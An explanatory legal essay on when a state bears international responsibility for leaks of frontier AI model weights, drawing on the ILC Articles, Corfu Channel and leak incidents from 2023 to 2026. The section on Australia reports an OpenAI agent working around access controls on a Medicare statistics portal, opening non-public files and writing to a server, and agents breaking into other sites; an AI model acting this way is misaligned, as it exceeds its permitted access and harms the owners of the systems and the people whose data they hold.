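# State responsibility under international law for leaks of frontier AI model weights

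## What a weight leak is and when a state answers for it

A weight leak is the loss of exclusive control over the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whether a thief copies them, an insider passes them on or the firm that trained the model releases them through carelessness. The weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. If people use a leaked copy to do harm in another country, that country's government may ask whether the state where the firm kept the weights is responsible for the leak. The law of state responsibility, which deals with the consequences of a state's breaches of international law, provides a method for deciding this. But no international court or tribunal has decided a case about a weight leak, and no treaty in force mentions model weights, so an answer has to come from general rules and from analogy with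 other kinds of harm.

### Weights and copies

The AI models now in wide use are very long calculations. A model turns a user's text or picture into numbers, combines these over many steps with other numbers called weights, and converts the result into an answer. The weights hold no useful information at first. Training changes them slightly, over and over, until the answers become good, which takes enormous computing power for the most capable models. A thief who takes the weights avoids this training and its cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, and describes weights as the learnable parameters in which a model's core intelligence lies.

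Most people use a frontier model without having its weights. They send requests to the developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and returns only the output. The developer can therefore refuse a request, keep a record, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over someone who has the weights. With suitable hardware, that person can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it and train it further, which can remove the refusals the developer built in. The hardware for a frontier model is expensive, which limits who can exploit a leak at first but does not help the developer recover the copy.

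Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a firm may not notice for some time that it has happened. Each copy works as well as the original and can be copied again. Recovering a stolen file, unlike recovering a stolen missile, does not establish that the thief no longer has it, because no inspection can show that the thief kept no duplicate. Courts can order deletion and websites can remove links, which may slow a model's spread, but nobody can recall every copy once some have reached unknown people. A legal duty that begins only after a leak can therefore protect much less than one that begins before it.

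### Routes and parties

Weights can leak through theft, insiders or careless release. In a theft, an outsider breaks into the firm's systems. An insider has lawful access and carries a copy out for money, from conviction or on behalf of a foreign service. In a careless release, the firm itself puts the weights within reach of others, for instance by leaving storage unsecured or sending copies to outside researchers without proper conditions. A firm that weighs the risks and publishes its weights on purpose has not suffered a leak, although its government may still face questions about having allowed it. Models have leaked since 2023, and RAND identified 38 distinct attack vectors, considering attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. The route matters in law chiefly because it changes what a government could reasonably have done. Rules on computer security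 are relevant to theft, staff vetting to insiders, and checks before release to carelessness.

Suppose a private company keeps its best model in state A. Criminals copy the weights and sell them, and a buyer in a third country uses the model to break into hospital computers in state B. A is the state of origin, meaning the state under whose jurisdiction the company held the weights when they leaked. B is the injured state, and may claim reparation, if a breach by A violated B's own rights, but harm in B's hospitals is not enough by itself. The company is not a party to a claim between the two states, though the victims may be able to sue it in national courts. The thief may also be another state, C, working through its intelligence service or hired hackers. A's government may then see itself as a fellow victim and resent B's claim.

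### The two elements of a wrongful act

Lawyers would begin with the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission published with a commentary on each article. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments regularly rely on them, and Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, call them the uncontroversial reference point for questions of state responsibility.

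Under Article 1, a state is internationally responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, an action or omission is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of that state's international obligations. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's own. A breach occurs when that conduct does not conform to what the obligation required.

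The Articles contain what the International Law Commission calls secondary rules, which apply once an obligation exists. The obligations themselves, or primary rules, come from treaties, custom and a few other sources. To win its case, State B would therefore have to identify a duty outside the Articles that bound A at the time of the leak. For model weights, this is likely to be the harder part of the claim.

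The Articles rule out some defences A might raise. Article 3 prevents a state from relying on its own law, so A could not defend itself by showing that its legislation required no security measures from AI firms. A also could not rely on the fact that nobody in its government meant to harm B, because only the act of the state matters unless the obligation itself requires intention or fault. Damage is not always required either. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law is in breach if it fails to do so, even if no other party has lost anything. Whether lax supervision of an AI firm could be a breach before anyone misused the weights would depend on how the particular duty was framed. Nor could A avoid responsibility by blaming C, since two states can be responsible for the same injury, each for its own conduct under its own obligations.

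### When a firm's lapse is the state's act

Under international law, the conduct of private persons is not, as such, the conduct of the state. The International Law Commission gave two reasons for not attributing to a state everything that its citizens and companies do. Responsibility should attach to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and the law should recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account. An early authority is the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was settling the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice. If a private developer leaves a server open and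 a hacker finds it, the conduct of both is likewise private.

The first exception is Article 4, which treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and even if the activity is commercial. If a ministry or a military laboratory held the weights and its staff failed to secure them, that failure would be easy to attribute to the state. Attribution is less clear if an insider leaked them. Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided that they act in their official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers who had failed to extort money from a French national took him to their barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that it gave them. An official's purely private acts are not attributed to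 the state. A civil servant who smuggled weights out to sell them could be acting in either a private or an official capacity, but the laboratory's failure to stop him would be official conduct in any event.

Article 5 covers government work by a private firm, but only where the law of the state empowers the firm to exercise elements of governmental authority and the firm is acting in that capacity at the time. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. Its use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock are not. Selling a model to the defence ministry makes an AI company a supplier and does not give it public authority. Nor would a licence to train large models, because the law must do more than permit an activity as part of general regulation. If a statute entrusted the company with deciding who may enter the country,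 and the company used its own model to decide, those decisions would be acts of the state. A leak from the company's research servers would still look much more like the sale of tickets, but it would be arguable whether a leak from the system that makes the entry decisions was an act of the state.

State ownership of a company is not usually enough to make the state responsible for the company's conduct. International law generally respects the separate identity of companies, and the Commission treated the conduct of a state-owned company as prima facie not attributable to the state unless the company exercises governmental authority. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up after the Iranian revolution to deal with disputes between the two countries, applied this approach when a state-owned oil company had in effect seized a claimant's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure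 to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state because the evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. Baetens (2021) notes a lack of clarity about when the acts of state-owned enterprises are attributable.

Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct in question. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, considered how much control this takes in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986. The United States had financed and supported the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held that heavy subsidies and general dependence were not enough to make the contras' violations American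 acts. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the *Tadić* case, though the Commission pointed out that the tribunal's task there concerned individual criminal responsibility and the rules of armed conflict.

Under the *Nicaragua* test, a government does not become responsible for its leading AI company's security failures just by subsidising the company and buying most of its output. An order to publish the weights, or to connect a protected system to the open internet, would be different, because the government would have instructed the very conduct that caused the leak. A harder case is a ministry that sets an impossible deadline, which the company meets by neglecting security. According to the Commission,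 a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that others will carry them out unlawfully, and attribution depends on whether the lapse was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. The same Article governs C's responsibility for hackers who are not formally part of its services, and the victim must again prove a real link between them and the state.

Under Article 11, conduct becomes a state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. The standard example is the militants' seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not treat the initial occupation as an act of Iran, but held that the continuing occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini and other organs had approved it and decided to prolong it. Approval alone is normally not enough. A minister in A who welcomed an accidental release as a benefit to researchers would be endorsing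 it, not adopting it. If freelance hackers stole the weights and gave them to C's intelligence service, the service's use of the model would be C's conduct under Article 4 from the start. The earlier theft would become C's act only if C had been behind it or clearly acknowledged and adopted it.

### The state's own failure

In the ordinary case, where a private developer has no public powers and no government orders, B therefore has little prospect of attributing the lapse to A. B has a better claim based on what A's own authorities failed to do. The embassy case has the same structure. The militants' acts were private in the first phase of the occupation, before Iran adopted them as its own, but Iran was still responsible because its authorities had not taken the steps evidently called for to protect the embassy.

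The same argument could apply to weights in several ways. A's legislature may have imposed no security requirements on firms whose models could do serious harm abroad. Its regulator may have had the power to inspect and never used it, or its police may have learned of a theft and neither pursued the thief nor warned anyone. Attribution presents little difficulty in these cases, because legislatures, regulators and police are all state organs under Article 4. The International Law Commission also observed that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on positive acts. The dispute would then be over whether A had a duty to act and how much that duty required.

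The standard is usually called due diligence, which is the care that a state must take, with the means reasonably available to it, to prevent harm by others. Schmid and Erceiş studied the papers in which governments have set out how international law applies to cyber operations, and found that some treat due diligence as a separate framework for cases where responsibility would otherwise be impossible to establish. They rightly reject this view, because a failure of diligence is an omission by the state, which Article 2 already covers. The standard also has a practical advantage for the victim, because B would not have to prove who broke into the company or whom the intruder worked for, which may be impossible in cyberspace.

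A claim would still need to rest on a specific duty. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, describes the conventional understanding that due diligence belongs to the primary rules, so its content varies from one obligation to another. He proposes that it should also become a general secondary rule for the conduct of non-state actors, but the 2001 Articles contain no such provision. Schmid and Erceiş acknowledge a controversy over whether due diligence in general includes prevention in advance or only a response to harmful operations. This matters greatly for weights, because a response comes too late to recover the copies.

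A state can in some settings be responsible well before a system causes injury. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that states incur responsibility if they fail to ensure, during development or procurement, that military AI complies with their international obligations. She considers many of her arguments relevant outside the military field, although a state's duty to build its own systems lawfully is quite different from a duty to make a private company protect its model weights.

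### Effort, outcome and payment without a breach

If B does establish a duty, whether the leak itself proves a breach depends on the kind of duty. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make the necessary effort, and the state may meet it even if the harm occurs. The European Court of Human Rights took this view of the protection of demonstrations in Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria. It said that governments must take reasonable and appropriate measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully, but cannot guarantee that outcome absolutely. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve the outcome. In Colozza v. Italy, an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison without his having had actual notice of the trial. The same Court asked whether Italy had achieved the result that the European Convention on Human Rights called for, a fair hearing.

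The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is useful here, though it is less sharp than the labels suggest. Even in Colozza, the Court examined what more Italy could have done, and the International Law Commission concluded that the classification had not determined the decision. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, and as Schmid and Erceiş explain, a state that took the required measures is not responsible even if harm follows. If A had imposed and enforced serious security rules and a foreign intelligence service defeated them anyway, B's claim would probably fail. Under an obligation of result, the escape of the weights would itself be a breach, whatever A had done to prevent it, but states would have to agree to such an obligation.

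States could also agree on liability without fault, a duty to pay for damage even where no obligation was breached. State responsibility does not always require fault either, but it does require a breach, and the 2001 Articles deal only with wrongful conduct. By 1998 the International Law Commission was already handling liability for the injurious consequences of lawful acts as a separate topic. The Commission mentioned compensation for property lawfully taken for a public purpose as a payment that a state may owe without having done anything wrong. A state owes money on this basis only where a particular rule provides for it. Under a treaty that made states of origin liable for damage from leaked weights, B would have to prove the leak, the damage and the causal link between them, but the quality of A's supervision would not matter. If A then refused to pay, it would breach the treaty, and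 the ordinary law of state responsibility would apply to that breach.

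## Leaks and near-leaks of model weights from 2023 to 2026

Any claim by State B would start from the facts of a particular leak, and few leaks are publicly documented. The two certain cases are Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had already given copies of the weights to outsiders. The incidents of 2026 involved far more capable models, but nobody has publicly shown that weights leaked in any of them.

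### LLaMA and Miqu

The American company Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for free access to the weights under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later an unknown person shared the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, through BitTorrent. Because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, there was no central server for Meta to shut down. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest model on ordinary laptops.

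Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but kept supplying the model to researchers. It also sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, and the websites removed some of this material. The American government took little public action. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risk of misuse. A month later Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

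Meta's release of LLaMA was careless, or at least optimistic, because the licence bound the people who accepted it but could not stop them from posting a link to the weights. A state harmed by a user of LLaMA would still have struggled to hold the United States responsible. It would have had to show that the user relied on the leaked files and not on the stronger model that Meta released for free in July 2023, and that a duty of care already covered research models like LLaMA in early 2023.

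In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model, which the company offered only as a service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He explained that Miqu was an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 so that a few customers could start work. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to save space. Instead of demanding its removal, Mensch suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. There is no sign that the French government or any other intervened.

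The way Miqu leaked makes it harder to determine which state would be responsible. Mensch did not name the customer, and the employee may have taken the copy from a computer outside France. If so, France could say it had no authority over the place where the leak happened, and the other state could say it had not known about the model. The state of origin is harder to identify once a developer has sent copies to customers abroad than when one firm guards a single copy.

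### Thefts and intrusions that stopped short of the weights

Insiders also take valuable material other than weights. In March 2024 the FBI arrested Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on charges of stealing more than 500 files of AI trade secrets to benefit companies in China. According to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, prosecutors said that for a year he copied text from Google's files into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which evaded Google's system for detecting such transfers. The files described the building blocks of Google's AI infrastructure, and the reported charges did not concern weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026. This method would not work for a frontier model's weights, whose files are vastly larger than a set of notes, but the case shows that a well-resourced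 firm can miss a simple theft for a long time.

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A release of the tool included a file from which outsiders could reconstruct the code, and copies spread quickly. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. No weights leaked, because Claude Code sent work to a Claude model but did not contain the model. A developer could conceivably release a weights file through a similar mistake, though the file's size would make it harder to overlook.

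A few weeks later, outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. The company had given Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a small group of firms including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase so they could strengthen their defences before attackers had a comparable model. Bloomberg then reported that a few unauthorised users had gained access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating access through an outside vendor's environment, and said it had so far found no compromise of its own systems. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone obtained weights. The users appear to have been able to send requests to the model, and Anthropic could stop this by cutting off their access.

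A stolen copy of Mythos would have been far more serious. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The same month, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, but objected that the government's security concern did not justify the step.

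The Associated Press did not link this directive to the April intrusion, but the directive is relevant to what a state of origin can do. A government that can decide at short notice who may use a private firm's model will find it harder to argue that it could not supervise how the firm guards the weights. However, the power to restrict a firm's customers does not automatically include the power to inspect its security.

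Competitors can also learn from a model without entering the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes distillation as training one model on data that another produces, such as its answers or reasoning. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale against leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The resulting model may be a capable imitation without the original's safeguards, so it could pose dangers to other states similar to those of a weight leak.

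The developer, however, keeps sole control of its weights and can improve its defences. In an internal test by the American company OpenAI, attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The agencies' reported warning concerned companies, so a claim against China would still require proof that the companies' conduct was attributable to the state.

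On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent AI developers letters about the theft of model weights. Letters from one member of Congress impose no duty on the firms and do not commit the United States to a legal position, but they make it harder for American authorities to claim later that nobody in Washington had considered the danger. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence services had already given technology companies a broader warning at Stanford University in 2023, that authoritarian regimes were intent on stealing their innovations. A general warning is not the same as knowledge that a particular firm is about to lose its weights.

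On the day of Khanna's letters, a team that searches OpenAI's premises for surveillance equipment found a recorder in a San Francisco conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said that it traced the device to one of its engineers, gradually limited his access to its systems and offices, and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a New York Times report. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company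 conference room* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* reports that OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, although the FBI's complaint identified it as a small circuit board that sells for $14. The article notes that it was unclear whether the engineer had acted alone, for another company or for a state. His Saudi nationality does not prove that Saudi Arabia was involved. OpenAI's own search team found the device, and he was arrested nine days later. A state of origin would want to cite such an arrest before a tribunal because it shows diligence in pursuing a suspect, but it is weak evidence of diligence in prevention.

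### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic's security under a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. Reports of the test appeared in November, and The Washington Post obtained a draft of Cathedral's findings. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

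Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and informed federal officials. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Post's article, Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' messages, model outputs, code or weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the access the same day. The companies disagree about how much this mattered, and both have something to gain. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its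 third-party software better.

An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration was harsher, telling the Post that if a newly founded company could get in, Chinese organisations would be unlikely to have much trouble. An injured state would quote him to show that the state of origin now knew about the weakness. But Cathedral entered administrative systems, and the same route may not lead to the weights. Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic* discusses the case alongside the recorder and a July intrusion in which researchers from Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's internal systems and received a reward. None of the three reached the models.

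By the end of November 2026, no developer or government appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. A theft may have gone unnoticed, though, and most of the evidence comes from the firms. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Vox that if China wanted the companies' secrets it would get them, and AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto that AI developments could not be adequately secured. Both remarks, reported by Nelson in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, are judgments about how well the firms would resist a state, not evidence that a state has succeeded. The firms are spending more on the problem. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be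 counterintelligence*.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

The incident that came closest to a dispute between states involved OpenAI losing control of a model's actions, although it kept the weights. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, was looking for figures on Australian health spending during an internal evaluation. It worked around access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that it had reached patients' records.

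OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after they had broken into Hugging Face. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, alerted the national cybersecurity centre five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

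Prime Minister Anthony Albanese of Australia telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and then made it public. According to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*, he said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems and set up a task force. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He promised immediate notice of any further breach and supported mandatory disclosure of such incidents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

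Australia does not appear to have made any public protest or claim against the United States. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain the breaches, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). He pursued general rules with other governments, and Australia joined more than 20 countries in a statement calling for global AI standards and human control. The United States could also have said that it was a victim too, since agents had reportedly entered the websites of its Commerce Department and its securities regulator.

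Australia may have stayed publicly silent for reasons other than believing that the United States owed it nothing. Governments often protest in private, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the information as not particularly sensitive. Under the 2001 Articles, a state loses a claim by waiving it or acquiescing in its lapse, and a few months of public silence would be unlikely to amount to either. The episode is also weak evidence of customary law, because neither government seems to have stated a legal position on what the United States should have done.

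OpenAI was also unusually useful to deal with because it could identify its own agent, reconstruct much of what the agent had done, and change how it monitored the next one. It could not have done any of this if a stranger had run a leaked copy of the model against the same portal.

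## Corfu Channel and what a state must know

Australia made no claim over OpenAI's agents, so it never had to show what the American government knew about them. A state that brought a claim over leaked weights would probably have to address the other government's knowledge early on. The leading authority on what a state must know is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), which concerned British warships and a minefield in Albanian waters. Albania lost even though nobody proved who had laid the mines, which makes the case attractive to a state that cannot identify who stole the weights. But the Court relied on Albania's knowledge of a particular danger inside its own territory, and leaked weights do their harm elsewhere.

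### The mined strait

The North Corfu Channel separates Albania from the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy swept a route through it in October 1944, checked the route twice in early 1945 and found no mines. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers in the channel. Albania then insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass, and Britain replied that they did not. On 22 October 1946 Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to test whether Albania would fire again.

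The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda. The other destroyer, *Volage*, took her in tow, struck a second mine and still brought her back to Corfu. Forty-four British officers and men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines at the same place. Albania suggested that somebody might have laid these mines after the explosions, but the damage to the ships matched mines of this type, and the Court found that both destroyers had struck mines in the newly laid field.

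Britain formally maintained that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence for this. Albania said that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain put more effort into showing that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, the former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, said he had seen two minesweepers take on mines at the port of Sibenik shortly before the explosions. The Court sent experts to Sibenik but still found the evidence insufficient, because so grave a charge required greater certainty. It also did not accept the alliance between Yugoslavia and Albania as proof that they had committed a crime together. The judgment did not identify the minelayers.

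### How the Court inferred knowledge

Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice refused to presume this from the location of the minefield. The court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there. Nor does control alone make the state prima facie responsible or shift the burden of proof, which remained with Britain.

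In Corfu Channel, the Court made it easier to prove that a state knew of an unlawful act on its territory. The state may have to explain the act, and it cannot simply answer that it knows nothing about the act or the culprits. It may also have to say, up to a point, how it used its means of inquiry. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory tends to keep direct evidence out of the victim's reach, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence and inference. The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, a demanding standard for a claim between governments.

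Albania had kept a close watch on the channel since May 1946, and this counted against it. It had fired towards passing ships and demanded that foreign vessels ask permission. An Albanian captain told the judges that look-out posts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It neither notified shipping nor investigated, whereas Greece had appointed a commission of inquiry at once. The Court thought this conduct would make sense if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

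The judges also asked whether the look-outs could have missed the operation. Their naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts watched from St George's Monastery, the site of one look-out post, as a motor ship 27 metres long went by without lights. They heard it at 1,800 metres and could see it at up to about 1,900 metres. They concluded that a normal look-out with binoculars, in normal weather, must have noticed the minelaying.

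The Court voted eleven to five to hold Albania responsible for the explosions. Judge Zoričić disagreed, arguing that Albania's odd behaviour proved little because its new government had no experience of international practice. He added that nobody knew which night the minelayers had come or what the weather had been like, and that the look-outs might have seen ships pass without realising they were about to lay mines. His objections show how much the inference depended on local facts. A claimant in a weights case would rarely have a physical site where experts could test what the state could have observed, as they did on the Albanian coast.

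Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge (what a state knew) from constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known, which the law therefore treats it as knowing). The Court found that Albania had actual knowledge, relying on indirect evidence. It mentioned what a state "ought to have known" only to say that control of territory did not establish it. The judgment therefore leaves open whether constructive knowledge would be enough on other facts.

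### The duty to warn and the cost of silence

Albania's counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the operation in time to warn shipping, so once the Court found that Albania knew, it had little left to decide about the law. The Court held that Albania should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. It based these duties on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication and every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory ..." for acts contrary to other states' rights. It did not apply the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, because that convention covered only wartime.

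Albania's duty depended on how much time it had. If somebody had laid the mines only the night before, a general notice to shipping might have been impossible, but Albania could still have warned the British squadron. Its look-outs reported the ships at about one o'clock. The *Saumarez* struck a mine almost two hours later, and the Albanian authorities attempted nothing in that time. The Court did not need to decide whether they should have stopped the minelayers or cleared the channel, because the failure to warn was enough to make Albania responsible.

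In *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949), the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the full £843,947 it claimed. Albania had disputed the Court's power to set compensation and did not appear at the hearing. The award consisted of £700,087 for the loss of the *Saumarez*, £93,812 for the damage to the *Volage*, and £50,048 for pensions, medical treatment and other costs of the deaths and injuries. The Court's experts valued the loss of the *Saumarez* slightly higher than Britain did, but the Court could not award more than Britain had asked for.

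Albania left the award unpaid for decades. In 1984 a British member of Parliament asked why the government had still not recovered the money from Albanian gold held by an international commission, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The two governments reached terms in Rome on 8 May 1992, according to *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992), a US State Department cable from the London embassy. Britain would approve the delivery of about 1,574 kilograms of gold to Albania, and Albania would pay Britain two million dollars. Both sides expressed regret. Albania settled the claim on 29 October 1996, nearly 47 years after the award, when the gold transfer was completed, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1996).

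### Proving what a government knew about weights

State B, whose hospitals suffered an attack by someone using a leaked model, could use the approach that helped Britain win. The company's logs, the regulator's files and any police reports would be in State A, so B could ask a tribunal to infer what A knew from the evidence B could get. That evidence would include A's behaviour after the leak. B could compare A's government to Albania's if it opened no investigation, or if it denounced press reports of the leak without checking them.

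A harder problem is that the people who notice a theft of weights are usually private employees. Albania's look-outs were soldiers, so their knowledge counted as the state's. When OpenAI discovered in August 2026 that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, that did not by itself mean the American government knew. If A's law required developers to report intrusions to a ministry, A would have actual knowledge from the day a report arrived. A government that supervises its AI firms closely may therefore be easier to sue than one that asks them nothing, which gives governments a reason to supervise less. Albania, too, might have had a better defence if it had not kept watch on its coast. The rule that a state cannot merely plead ignorance reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a government could truthfully explain that it had no means of finding out.

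A might also refuse to hand over its files. In Corfu Channel, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships were on a spying mission. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events themselves suggested. Much of what a government knows about attempts to steal frontier weights is likely to be classified, and B could not count on a tribunal to infer that files A withheld would have hurt A's case.

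B would also take a legal risk by collecting the evidence itself. Britain defended its November minesweeping partly by arguing that it had to secure the mines before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance. If B's intelligence service broke into the developer's servers to copy the logs, A would cite this part of the judgment.

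### Weak security, a theft in progress and copies at large

The comparison with Albania also depends on what A knew. If A's regulator has read an audit showing that a developer stores its weights insecurely, the regulator knows of a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. Albania would have been in a similar position if it had known only that its coast was poorly guarded and that someone might mine the channel. The Court asked what Albania did about mines already in the water, not whether it should have prepared for the possibility of mining. Corfu Channel therefore gives B little support for a claim that A should have made its companies improve their security.

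Some accounts of due diligence go further. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) describes the standard as applying where a state is aware of a risk or anticipates it. By that standard, the audit might be enough. But a duty to act on a foreseeable risk is different from a duty to act on a known danger, and the best support for the former is in the cases on pollution.

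The analogy is much stronger for a theft in progress. A's intelligence service might see a huge transfer of data leaving a developer's servers for an address linked to State C. It would then know of a specific event inside A's territory, and a call to the company might stop it. Frontier model files are large, so A could have hours or days to act, compared with Albania's two hours. If A's officials watched and did nothing, perhaps to protect their source inside C, B could fairly compare them to the Albanian coastal command.

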